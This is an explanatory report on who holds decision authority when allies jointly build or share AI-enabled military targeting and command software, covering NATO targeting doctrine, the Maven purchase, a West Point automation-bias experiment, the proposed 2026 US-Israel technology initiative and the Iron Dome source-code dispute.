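# Who decides on lethal force when allies build military AI targeting and command software together

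## How a strike is decided and what it means to build the software together

Armed forces now choose many of their targets with the help of software. Command and control (C2) software gathers information for commanders and sends their orders to forces and weapons. AI decision-support systems, a newer kind, find, rank or recommend targets or actions but leave the formal decision to a person. States that expect to fight together want to share such systems, and some have begun to fund, design or build them jointly. A commander from one state may then approve a strike based on a recommendation partly shaped by another state's code, data or updates.

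The resulting dispute is about decision authority, the legal and military power to order, approve or refuse a strike. A state that joins a software project formally keeps that power, but it can still depend on an ally for information about any strike it might refuse. Allies quarrelled over the same dependence in missile interceptor and fighter aircraft programmes well before AI, and much of the evidence comes from those programmes.

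### One strike, from detection to damage assessment

American and NATO forces follow much the same process for a planned strike. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (November 2021) divides it into six phases. In an invented example, a drone films lorries unloading crates at a warehouse on the edge of a town, and an analyst suspects it is an ammunition depot.

Before the drone takes off, the commander has set objectives, and the North Atlantic Council, where every member government has a seat, has approved the categories of target that forces may attack and the level of collateral damage it will permit. AI plays little part in this first phase. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes AI support for such high-level aims as more an aspiration than a reality.

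In the second phase, target development, analysts establish what the warehouse is, exactly where it is, what it does and why it matters to the enemy. AI is reportedly already used in this phase. Software can detect the lorries in the footage, connect them with other intelligence and rank the warehouse against hundreds of other candidates. Blanchard and Bruun describe how a system can also nominate a person as a target because their habits resemble those of people already under suspicion. Intelligence staff then check the evidence. The first approval comes from a Target Validation Board, which the commander or a delegate chairs with legal advisers present. The board decides whether the warehouse is a lawful target that serves the objectives.

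The third phase matches a weapon to the target and estimates the civilian harm. Software can propose the munition, and one American start-up has advertised a chatbot for this. Some commentators think AI could also improve the harm estimate by mapping the infrastructure around a site. NATO relied on the United States in this phase even before AI, because it has no method of its own for estimating collateral damage and uses the American one. The technical data and computer models for a weapon typically stay with the states that use it, so not every member can see them. NATO's shared target database also derives mainly from an American one.

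In the fourth phase, the commander decides by approving the prioritised target list, which is a formal order to attack the targets on it. If the expected harm from attacking a target exceeds the limit that higher authorities have delegated, the decision goes up the chain of command, in sensitive cases as far as the council.

In the fifth phase, an air headquarters adds the warehouse to its orders for the day and a crew flies the mission. AI can help track the target in the meantime. Blanchard and Bruun note that Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile-phone locations to alert operators when a person already chosen as a target reaches a given place. Whoever carries out the attack must still call it off if the warehouse turns out not to be a military object, or if the harm would be excessive. In the sixth phase, analysts assess the damage, count civilian casualties and advise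 whether to strike again. They sometimes use software that detects damage in images.

Some targets appear during the day's operations and can't wait, so staff go through the same steps quickly. AI's main appeal in these cases is speed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Twenty people there used the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled targeting and command platform from the American company Palantir, to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand people in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war of the United States and Israel against Iran, the same system reportedly got information to senior American commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

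Maven is a decision-support system, so it can do harm only if someone accepts its output and acts on it. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The difference can depend on a setting. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator fires, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages the target by itself. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) uses the term "support" because it is standard, but points out that the word assumes a benefit and that such a system can also weaken the human role in a decision.

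### How states keep command of their forces in a coalition

Suppose now that the drone is American, the aircraft Danish and the commander Italian. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), each state transfers authority over its forces for a function, time and place that it sets, and it keeps full command of them throughout. The Italian commander typically receives operational control, the authority to direct the Danish aircraft on set tasks. This authority covers only the plan that the council has approved, and the commander must normally leave the structure of the Danish contingent intact. A wider authority, operational command, usually goes to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, NATO's strategic-level commander for operations. No commander can delegate more authority than he or she received.

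Two sets of written limits bind the forces that countries lend to a NATO operation. The first is the rules of engagement, the orders authorised by the council on when, where and how they may use force. The second is set nationally, since every contingent remains subject to its own country's law and governments add their own restrictions, called "caveats". *NATO at War* (2014) explains that because the alliance decides by consensus, reluctant members can stay out of an operation, contribute only what they choose, or restrict what their contingent may do.

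The last safeguard is a person with a veto, whom soldiers call the red card holder. *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare* (Jacobsen and Andersen, 2019) traces the practice through two decades of air campaigns led by NATO or the United States. A central American headquarters assigns targets to jets from several nations, and each nation's own team must approve a target before that nation's jets may strike it. NATO's targeting manual calls the person with the veto the "national approval authority". He or she has legal, policy and targeting advisers, and sends any target beyond his or her own limits back to the capital for clearance.

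So the Danish government can keep its own aircraft out of the strike but cannot prevent the strike itself, because the commander may assign the warehouse to another country's aircraft. A red card's usefulness also depends on the information its holder has, a weakness that a Dutch air strike on the Iraqi town of Hawija exposed in 2015.

### Building it jointly, buying it, or receiving its results

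Allies can come to rely on each other's targeting software in three quite different ways, and public debate tends to run them together.

In co-development, two or more states fund, design or build the system together. Each has engineers in the project and, at least in principle, a say in what the software does. In a purchase, a state or alliance buys the system from a company in an allied country. The customer can ask for changes or buy elsewhere, but it did not design the product. In the third arrangement, one state runs the system and shares only its output, such as coordinates, a ranked list or a damage report. NATO has long handled intelligence this way, and it goes further with offensive cyber operations, where the state that owns the capability keeps control of it. NATO staff may have little insight into how the capability works, though the state must supply enough information for a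 legal review.

NATO bought its own Maven system from Palantir, in a deal that the alliance's procurement arm, the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), closed on 25 March 2025. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) lists intelligence fusion, targeting, planning and faster decisions among its uses, and reports that the procurement took six months from requirement to purchase, one of the quickest in NATO's history. A representative of NATO's military headquarters told Janes (2025) that the allies had agreed to buy from a single source and that Maven was already active in nine member states. Defense Daily's *NATO Acquires Maven For Military Planning And Operations Office* reports that the contract's value is undisclosed and that an American agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, manages the Pentagon's version. The Joint Warfare Centre (2025),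 which trains NATO headquarters, calls the system the alliance's first AI-enabled command and control system for warfighting and credits Palantir with developing, delivering and implementing it. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) noted that the deal came at an awkward moment, with Europe and Washington at odds over tariffs, Ukraine and the future of the alliance.

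Whichever way allies choose, they bargain over more or less the same items.

| Item | What it is | What an ally lacks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership rights | Legal title to the software, with the right to copy, license or modify it | A say over who else uses it or changes it |
| Source code | The human-readable program text | The means to inspect or change the software independently |
| Training data | The images, signals and labels from which a model learned | A way to find out what the model has never seen |
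| Model weights | The numbers a model acquires in training, which determine its outputs | The ability to run, test or retrain the model on its own machines |
| Updates | Corrections, new versions and fresh data on threats | A system that keeps up with the enemy |
| Hosting | The computers on which the system runs | Certainty that the system will stay on, and privacy for its own queries |
| Export approval | The right of a state that supplied or funded technology to refuse its passage to another state | Freedom to pass the system on to a partner |

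A state can have one of these items without the others. It can own half of a program on paper, for example, and still have to wait for its partner to send the next update. Source code, which states have traditionally sought in such negotiations, is also less useful with AI than with older software, because much of a model's behaviour depends on its weights and the data used to train them. A partner with the code but not the weights can see how the system loads a picture and draws a box around a lorry, but can learn very little about why it mistook the lorry for a missile launcher. Most governments ultimately want operational sovereignty, the ability to use, maintain and adapt a system without another state's permission or help, and no single item in the table is enough to provide it.

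### How an ally can shape a choice without making it

In the warehouse example, the software might score 400 candidate sites and show the officer the top twenty. Engineers in a partner country set how much lorry traffic counts towards the score. If they raise that weight in the next update, the warehouse could climb from 150th to 12th. Nobody abroad has given an order, and the national commander must still approve the strike and the red card holder can still refuse it, but both are now considering a target that the software would not have shown the officer a week earlier.

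This is hard to avoid because, as Blanchard and Bruun explain, decision-support systems move some targeting decisions, such as what a type of target looks like, back to design and development. In a joint programme, some of the people who make those decisions work for another government. Yilma Makonnen's *Epistemic Delegation* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes how suppliers gain influence through such software. The software filters what enters the picture of the battlefield and makes some items more prominent than others. It is hard for outsiders to inspect how that picture was produced, and users who build their routines around the system struggle to give it up. Makonnen is writing about private firms such as Palantir in Ukraine, but the mechanism is the same when the supplier is an allied state.

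A veto is a poor remedy for this kind of influence because the red card holder can refuse only what the software displays. The holder can reject the site ranked 12th but will not learn that a better target was ranked 21st, or that the map omits a clinic next door. If the red card team also relies on the same harm estimate as the commander, its approval is not an independent check of that estimate.

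Researchers disagree about how much human judgement remains in such conditions. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, study the systems that Israel has reportedly used since October 2023 and argue that software which identifies, selects and nominates targets can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Kahn and colleagues, by contrast, think that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. On that reading, the decisive choice was still human and national, but it was made when somebody set that confidence threshold, well before any particular strike. Both accounts concern one state using its own systems. In a joint programme, the allies may negotiate the threshold,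 or one may receive software with a default that nobody on its side ever examined.

Makonnen grants that a shared platform may keep better records than a scattered intelligence process. Better records would make a bad strike easier to reconstruct, but only for a state that has access to them.

### Do people simply follow the recommendation?

The argument so far depends on people tending to accept what a system proposes. Researchers call over-reliance on a machine's output automation bias. People can also make the opposite error and reject good machine advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly and the crew overrode it.

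There has been little direct evidence on how soldiers behave, and their experiment supplies some. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took part. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They then received a recommendation, apparently from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and participants could keep or change their first answer. Each did ten rounds, five easier and five harder, and received no advice in some of them.

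In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials (20 of 516) and the public in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592). Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was correct, so this mistake was impossible. For rounds with wrong advice only, the estimated rates, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI, are 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

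The cadets and the public hardly differed in algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. A careful reader might be wary of these figures, and the arithmetic supports that doubt.

With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with advice. That is close to the 516 in the count, so the count seems to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the advice. A cadet whose first answer was right and who kept it would then look like one who distrusted the AI. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

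The cadets' lower rate of wrong switches is a more reliable finding, and it is evidence against the idea that military people will approve whatever a machine proposes. It does not show that military training is the reason, because the cadets knew more about AI from the start, they scored 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52, and public contact with AI grew during the three years between the two surveys. Students answering a twelve-minute survey for a little course credit are also in a very different situation from staff in a wartime headquarters.

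The larger gap between the experiment and the use of jointly built software is the task. Participants made up their own minds before any advice arrived, and they could check the advice against the picture. The calculations exclude the harder rounds because nobody could verify the answers. An officer using a partly foreign model starts with its ranked list and may have no way to check it. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, and it did not vary the adviser's nationality.

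One result may still apply to joint programmes. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent against 4.6), while it made almost no difference whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm. In a joint programme, the assurance that a system has been tested may come from the ally.

### Five questions about any shared system

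One country can thus hold formal command over a strike while another has practical influence over it. Asking five narrower questions is a better way to identify both countries than asking "who decides?" For NATO's Maven, some of these questions can be answered more fully than others from public information.

1. Who gives the order? With Maven this is the NATO commander who holds the authority to approve an attack, exactly as before the purchase.
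2. Who can block it? Each state can, for its own forces, through its caveats and its red card holder. The council can also refuse to approve a whole category of targets.
3. Who can withhold or degrade the software? To degrade it is to leave it running but worse, for instance by delaying updates. Palantir delivers the system, and NCIA's announcement contains no terms on updates, on hosting or on what would happen in a serious quarrel with Washington.
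4. Who can inspect it? A full answer would cover the code, the weights, the training data and the logs of past recommendations. The announcement has no terms on these either.
5. Who answers for the result? The commander and the state whose forces strike remain answerable, and states also have a duty to review new weapons for legality. Whether a state that helped to build the software shares the responsibility is a harder question of international law.

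## The proposed United States–Israel Defense Technology Cooperation Initiative, 2026

NATO bought Maven from a company. In 2026 the US Congress considered a measure closer to co-development with Israel, which would have directed the Pentagon to look for Israeli and jointly developed technology, including AI, and to help bring it into American systems. Negotiators removed the measure in December. It produced no software, so it offers no evidence of how a jointly built system behaves in a war. Its public drafts do show how much say an ally was to have, how that changed within a few months, and how far the claims on both sides match the text.

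### From the FUTURES Act to the defence bill

In February 2026, Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, and Don Davis, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the *United States–Israel FUTURES Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill opened with a statement of opinion that the United States must "more rapidly integrate" Israeli and jointly developed defence technology into its own forces. It would create a United States–Israel Defense Technology Cooperation Initiative for this purpose and authorise $150 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029.

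The initiative was to cover ten fields, two of which bear directly on how forces find and choose targets: "Artificial intelligence, quantum, machine learning, and autonomous systems" and "Network integration, data fusion, and contested logistics". Data fusion combines reports from many sensors into a single picture, which is much of what command and control software does. Within these fields, the Pentagon was to identify technologies useful for "integration into United States systems and programs of record". A program of record is a military project with its own approved plan and place in the budget, and technology that gets into one usually stays for years.

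In May the proposal moved into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy and authorises military spending, as Section 224 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman's Mark*. The House later renumbered it Section 219. The drafters copied most of the FUTURES Act, including the lines on AI and data fusion, but loosened some of the wording. They made technologies candidates for "potential integration" and changed "shall" to "may" in the provision that the work proceed through the listed fields. They also removed a mention of Golden Dome, the missile shield planned for the United States.

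Both chambers also dropped the $150 million a year from their versions, according to the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), a Washington group that campaigns for closer defence ties with Israel and had recommended a measure of this kind.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote its own version, Section 1217, sponsored by Republican Ted Budd and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand. By JINSA's comparison, it covered nearly the same fields as the House bill, with Golden Dome added back. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* records that the committee approved its whole defence bill by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June, after considering it in closed session.

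### Who had to agree

The three versions differ most on the role of Israel's government.

| | FUTURES Act | House, Section 224, later 219 | Senate committee, Section 1217 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's defence minister | Must concur | Not mentioned | Must be consulted |
| Who runs it | US Secretary of Defense | An executive agent whom the secretary names | Left open |
| New money | $150 million a year for three years | None | None |
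| AI among the fields | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Golden Dome | Yes | No | Yes |

Under the FUTURES Act, the secretary was to establish the initiative "with the concurrence of the Minister of Defense of Israel", so Israel could have stopped it from starting by withholding consent. The requirement applied only to founding the programme, not to individual projects or strikes. It added less than it seems to, because the initiative would have needed Israel's cooperation anyway. It might still have helped Israel in bargaining, because a government whose consent the law requires can ask for something in return, such as a say over who else may buy the resulting technology.

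The House committee removed the minister from its text. Israel kept a say only in the tenth field, which covers other emerging technologies "as jointly agreed by the United States and Israel". The Senate committee took a middle course, which JINSA describes as requiring the secretary to act in consultation with the minister. *Israel Defense Tech is a Boon, Not Threat to U.S* (Kenney and Havdala, 2026), also published by JINSA, describes the two officials as coordinating. Under either description, the American secretary has to talk to the minister but doesn't need the minister's permission.

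The House text creates no joint command and gives Israel no vote on American strikes. It does not address targeting, rules of engagement or the chain of command. Its closest reference to operations is a line on joint exercises and information-sharing, meant to make forces readier to use what the two countries have developed.

Some of the public argument was about a merger of armed forces. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote on X that the measure "means to integrate our military with Israel's military". Kenney and Havdala report that Jackson replied that the word referred to putting useful technologies into American systems and acquisition pipelines. Jackson was right about the text, but that reading doesn't settle what an ally gains when its technology is inside another country's systems, a question Khanna's slogan obscured.

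### What an executive agent could overrule

The House draft replaced the Israeli minister with an American official, an "executive agent" as defined in Department of Defense Directive 5101.01. The secretary was to designate this agent to be responsible for "synchronizing cooperative efforts between the United States and Israel".

The Quincy Institute's *Cooperation without Oversight* gives the fullest public account of what the title of executive agent would have meant. Quincy, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, opposed the measure. According to the paper's account of the directive, an executive agent is the head of a Pentagon component, such as a military department or a defence agency. The secretary or deputy secretary gives that person specific responsibilities for an activity involving two or more components. Within those responsibilities,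 the agent's authority takes precedence over that of other component officials who perform related functions.

The Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration manages the risks of passing defence technology to other countries. Quincy argued that an executive agent for Israel could overrule this office, and that the agent's whole task would be to "expand and accelerate" cooperation. Quincy added that no other partner, including Britain, Japan, Australia and NATO, has such an advocate inside the Pentagon.

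Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said that the same clause created no new programmes and would make existing ones easier to oversee by naming one senior official to coordinate them. He called the idea that it ceded authority to a foreign government "simply ridiculous".

The directive's wording, as Quincy reports it, supports part of the warning. It does give the agent precedence, which Rogers's description omits, and the bill gave the agent a task that favoured cooperation. But the precedence applies only within the assigned scope. The bill assigned the agent to synchronise cooperation, not to decide whether to release a sensitive technology. Whether release decisions counted as "related functions" would have depended on how the secretary drafted the appointment. The secretary could have excluded security reviews in a sentence, but if the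 appointment had left the matter vague, the agent would have had a good argument for precedence in every dispute.

The bill also contained two safeguards. It required joint research to protect sensitive technology and the security interests of both countries, and it required the secretary to coordinate with the State and Commerce departments "to ensure consistency with existing laws and regulations". The State Department's arms-export licensing would therefore have continued independently of the agent, as Quincy concedes.

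That second safeguard is weaker for AI than for most weapons. Quincy notes that no statute bars AI cooperation with Israel and that the limits come from policy, classification and technology control lists. The clause would have protected the limits that are formal regulations, but it is much less clear that it would have protected an internal control list or a security official's advice against a particular transfer. An agent could have obeyed every law and still pressed colleagues to relax such a list or disregard such advice.

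Quincy's claim is reasonable as a forecast of pressure within the Pentagon. Its stronger statement, that the agent would have had precedence "over nearly the entire DoD bureaucracy" on defence technology cooperation with Israel, goes further than the text supports. The legal argument is also incomplete, because Quincy cites the directive as issued in 2002 and later amended, while the bill refers to the one issued on 7 February 2022. Any real dispute would have depended on the later wording.

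### The case for the initiative

Supporters mainly cited Israel's experience of war. Adam Smith of Washington, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said that the United States has these partnerships because Israel "is actually having to fight". He argued that drone and missile attacks had forced Israel to develop technologies that then benefited American forces. Smith also said the initiative was nothing new, since the two countries already ran three joint development programmes.

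The American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), the best-known pro-Israel lobby in Washington, made a similar argument. Its memo of 4 June, *United States-Israel Defense Technology Cooperation Initiative* (2026), argued that both allies had to innovate faster as the threats to them grew. In a later statement, AIPAC presented the House provision as a way to make decades of cooperation more efficient.

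Kenney and Havdala give concrete examples. Iranian drones killed seven American service members in two attacks during the 2026 war. In June the United States gave the Israeli firm Smart Shooter a contract for a device that attaches to a Marine's rifle and helps to hit drones. Israel has also fielded Iron Beam, a laser developed partly with American money. They say it destroys a drone within seconds for a few dollars a shot, compared with tens of thousands for an Iron Dome interceptor, and that the United States still lacks mobile land-based lasers in significant numbers. If an ally has already learned these lessons through hard experience, it is wasteful to relearn them from scratch.

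Kenney and Havdala's argument on AI is weaker. They name software that identifies targets and combines battlefield data as a field for cooperation, and they point to a joint statement on AI that the two governments signed in January 2026. They write that Israeli AI helped locate hostages and Hamas fighters in Gaza, which they say shows that such tools can protect civilians. A laser can be judged by how many drones it shoots down, but judging targeting software requires knowing how often it picked the wrong person, and they give no such figure. Dorsey and Bo, by contrast, worry about how little room Israel's systems leave for human judgement. Officials running an American programme that took over this software would need its error rates to judge which account to believe.

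Supporters answered criticism about money and control by noting that the initiative included no additional funding for Israel. JINSA pointed out that Congress would still have had to approve and fund any new joint programme, as it does every year with the existing ones.

### The case against it

Members of both parties opposed the section. Khanna tried to strike it in committee and lost on a voice vote. He then joined Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, and Jim McGovern, a Massachusetts Democrat, in proposing a House floor amendment to remove it. In their summary, which appears in the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026), they warned that the section would bring Israel into the Pentagon's most sensitive research and data-sharing, and singled out AI, network integration and data fusion.

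Opponents' best argument was that the law was unnecessary. Quincy matched each of the initiative's tasks to a power the government already has. The president can sign joint research projects with friendly countries outside NATO. The Pentagon can license, co-produce and buy equipment, which is how it acquired Iron Dome and Trophy, an Israeli system that protects American Abrams tanks. The only real barrier Quincy found is a rule reserving certain categories of item for suppliers in the United States and a few close allies. Supporters' own examples largely support this argument. The Marines, for instance, got their rifle device in June, six months before Congress decided on the initiative.

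Critics reasoned that if the law permitted little that was new, its purpose must have been to build momentum. In a letter of 10 November, which the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026) published, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and other senators asked congressional leaders to drop both versions. They wrote that the agreements would give Israel "leverage over American weapons systems and military technology". They cited one precedent, the use of a co-production agreement to keep American Iron Dome batteries from reaching Ukraine. They also feared dependencies that later governments would find expensive to undo. Quincy illustrated the same point with the example of Türkiye, whose removal from the F-35 fighter programme in 2019 immediately cost more than half a billion dollars.

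Another objection concerned democratic control. The group New Policy's *The National Defense Authorization Act FY 2027 (Sec. 219 and Sec. 1217)* argued that embedding Israeli technology in American supply chains would shield military ties from the yearly vote on spending. JINSA replied that Congress funds everything annually. This is correct but incomplete, because the money for an Israeli component in an American tank or command system is in the budget for that tank or system. Members of Congress can now vote against a budget line for military aid to Israel, but they might have to vote against funding the whole tank or system to cut an Israeli component in it.

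The House text did, however, require a report to Congress every year until 2030, describing each technology that had moved into American programmes, and periodic public updates. These would probably have given members better information, although their vote would have been harder.

Critics had weaker evidence about where the idea came from. In committee, Khanna said that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had written to a member of Congress to get the section included. Jackson answered that he was the section's author and had never received such a letter. The senators later quoted a real letter, in which Netanyahu thanked Marlin Stutzman, an Indiana Republican, for a separate resolution endorsing what Netanyahu called "my plan" to move from aid to partnership. The letter is good evidence that Netanyahu wanted the general shift, but it does not show that he asked for Section 219.

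Khanna also said the amendment would stop the United States from "financing and enabling" Israeli war crimes. Kenney and Havdala replied that the initiative carried no funds and that Israeli forces follow the law of armed conflict, citing a JINSA task force. The lack of funds answers the charge of financing but not of enabling, since joint research can help a partner's targeting without any transfer of money. The claim about Israeli conduct comes from an organisation with a declared interest. Khanna's charge also fits the bill loosely, because the bill mainly described Israeli technology flowing into American systems.

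### What influence the initiative could have created

If the initiative had passed and an American programme had licensed an Israeli model for spotting missile launchers in drone footage, an American officer would still have approved every strike under American rules of engagement, and could have rejected any of the model's recommendations. The United States would have been accountable for the result.

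Israeli engineers, however, would have chosen the model's training images. If the licence covered only the finished model, not the training data or the right to retrain it, the Americans would have had to go back to the supplier each time the enemy changed its camouflage. Israel's government might also have had a say in whether an update could leave the country and whether the United States could pass the system to a third state.

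Whether Israel would have gained this influence would have depended on contracts that were never written. The House text required the executive agent to establish "frameworks for joint ventures, licensing agreements, and United States-based" production, but it set no minimum terms for source code, model weights, training data or the right to make changes. Production on American soil would have been a sensible protection for hardware, because a foreign government cannot easily close a factory in Texas. It does little for software, because a factory can assemble a device without having the right to change its software.

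The senators' letter somewhat overstates the leverage Israel would gain from American dependence. The United States is by far the larger partner and can afford to pay for a replacement, and Israel would risk a great deal by cutting off American forces in wartime. Israel therefore seems unlikely to threaten openly to withhold updates. It is more plausible that Israel would refuse to let Washington pass a system to someone else, and the Ukrainian precedent involved a refusal of that kind.

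Influence would more probably have come through design choices that nobody thought of as political, such as a confidence threshold set to suit Israeli commanders in Gaza. American officers who kept that default would have taken on the same tolerance for error, unless somebody on their side had tested it and had the rights to change it. Section 219 provided for a senior official to speed the adoption of such technology but did not require anyone to examine the defaults first.

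### Intelligence that a president could not freely withhold

A companion measure in the Senate Intelligence Committee's authorisation bill, which Congress usually folds into the defence act, would have limited American leverage over Israel. Quincy cites the measure as Section 622 of a draft, while the senators' letter cites it as Section 618.

The measure would have required the executive branch to "expand and enhance intelligence sharing with the Government of Israel". It also provided that this sharing "shall not be suspended, reduced, or otherwise materially limited". Intelligence from an ally can include the location of a target, so a rule on sharing also indirectly governs who can slow another country's strikes. Normally the state that owns the intelligence can stop sending it, but Congress would have restricted the executive branch's power to do so.

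Van Hollen and the other senators argued that the measure would prevent a president from cutting the sharing even when national security required it. They called this especially troubling because of public reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency had raised its assessment of the counterintelligence threat from Israel to the highest level. In their letter, they did not mention an exception that Jewish Insider (2026) had reported in June, which allowed the administration to limit the sharing if it documented a "specific and identifiable national security concern" and notified Congress. A Defense Intelligence Agency warning about Israeli spying would presumably qualify, so the senators overstated the restriction.

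The exception was still narrow. A president might believe that Israel was using American intelligence in strikes that killed too many civilians, and want to share less as pressure until the practice changed. It is not clear that disapproval of Israel's conduct alone would have been enough. The president could try to describe it as a security concern, for instance because the strikes put American troops in the region at risk of retaliation, but would have had to make that case to Congress in writing. The bill was more cautious about the Arab states that have normalised relations with Israel under the Abraham Accords, calling for wider sharing with them too, except with any that maintained intelligence, defence or technology cooperation with an American adversary.

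### What negotiators dropped and what continues

On 30 June the House rejected the terms for debating the defence bill by 224 votes to 198, according to the House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 8800* (2026). The House passed the bill in July with Section 219 still in it. Israel National News' *House passes defense bill expanding deep US-Israel tech cooperation* (2026) put the total at $1.15 trillion, including $750 million for joint programmes with Israel. The Senate did not hold a debate that month, because a motion to move towards one failed on 14 July despite a majority of 50 to 46, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Negotiators therefore had a bill passed by the House and a Senate bill approved only by a committee.

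On 8 December the Washington Post reported that lawmakers were expected to drop both the technology initiative and the intelligence measure. Anadolu's *US lawmakers set to drop controversial Israel defense integration plan*, which relayed the story, linked the decision to growing divisions in Congress over the war with Iran and over closer military ties with Israel. People familiar with the talks had cautioned that omitted provisions might return in the rush to avoid a government shutdown. The next day Zengerle (2026), in *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say*, reported for Reuters that both measures had been dropped.

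The compromise text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, lists no initiative with Israel among its research provisions. Section 219 concerns the modernisation and cyber protection of weapon systems, and Section 224 concerns a training simulator for the Indo-Pacific. Anadolu's *ABD'nin 2027 savunma bütçesi tasarısının son halinde İsrail ile işbirliği maddesi*, a Turkish-language report on the 4,110-page bill, also found neither the defence cooperation provisions nor those on intelligence.

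Most of the underlying cooperation never depended on the initiative. Both chambers' bills had separately backed $500 million for missile defence, in line with a ten-year 2016 agreement, and JINSA lists a further $100 million each for work on tunnels and on countering drones. A joint Operations Technology Working Group, whose subjects include AI and autonomy, has existed since late 2021. The defence act for fiscal 2026 also requires the Pentagon to convene a group to study closer integration of the two countries' defence industries. The senators noted in their letter that the president can sign new agreements with Israel under existing law.

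AI seems to have received a small share of the money so far. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Foreign Aid to Israel* lists $500 million for missile defence in a Pentagon budget document from spring 2025, $55 million for countering drones, $47.5 million for tunnels and $20 million for "emerging technologies". If AI falls under "emerging technologies", it shares about 3 per cent of the total with other new fields.

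The balance between aid and cooperation may shift anyway. Anadolu reports that President Trump has said Washington will halt its $4 billion in annual military assistance to Israel but continue to sell it weapons. If joint projects then expand to replace that aid, they will operate under ordinary agreements between the two governments. Critics of Section 219 got rid of an official with a mandate to promote Israeli technology, but they also lost the section's requirement that the Pentagon give Congress an annual list of what had entered American systems.

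## Iron Dome and Arrow: withheld source code and export vetoes

The 2026 bill would have brought Israeli technology into American systems without settling who got the source code. The US Army had already tried to integrate Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets. It bought two batteries in 2019 but could not connect them to its own command network and hardly used them. Iron Dome's software is older and simpler than today's AI, but the two allies argued over code, technical models and the right to pass the system on, all of which partners in an AI project would also want.

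### What American money bought

The Israeli arms company Rafael developed Iron Dome. A battery consists of a radar, a control centre and launchers for Tamir interceptor missiles. The Cipher Brief explains that the system fires only at projectiles that threaten the area it protects, roughly 60 square miles. American funding began in 2011, after Israeli engineers had designed the system and in the year Israel first deployed it. The United States has since contributed nearly $3 billion. In return it gained a share of the manufacturing, and American factories have made Iron Dome components since 2014, but it did not receive the source code.

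Congress then pushed the Army to buy Iron Dome. Janes' *USMC continues Iron Dome evaluation, no outstanding cybersecurity or integration challenges* reports that the defence act for fiscal 2019 required four batteries, to fill a gap in defences against cruise missiles. The Army signed for two in August 2019. The House Armed Services Committee's official record, *The Fiscal Year 2021 Army and Marine Corps Ground Systems Modernization Programs* (2020), puts the sum awarded by then at $287.5 million, which covered adapting the system, the two batteries and 48 extra interceptors. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Scraps Missiles Over Cybersecurity Concerns* gives a higher figure, $373 million, and says the Army had planned to spend another $600 million by 2023 on two more batteries and on components.

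In June 2018 the Army had given Raytheon, Rafael's American partner, a $2.6 million contract to connect the American version of the Tamir to a US launcher and the Army's command network. That work stopped in April 2019 because the companies were "unable to provide necessary source code" and detailed simulations. Four months later the Army signed the much larger contract anyway, presumably because Congress had told it to buy.

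### What General Murray said and what the press reported

On 5 March 2020 General John Murray, who led the Army's modernisation command, told a House subcommittee that the Army believed it could not integrate the Iron Dome batteries, blaming "some interoperability challenges, some cyber challenges, and some other challenges". He did not mention source code. During a recess, a reporter for Breaking Defense (2020) asked whether the Army could integrate them if Rafael handed over its proprietary data. "We don't know yet," Murray replied. He added that if stand-alone systems were the best the Army could get, it did not want two more.

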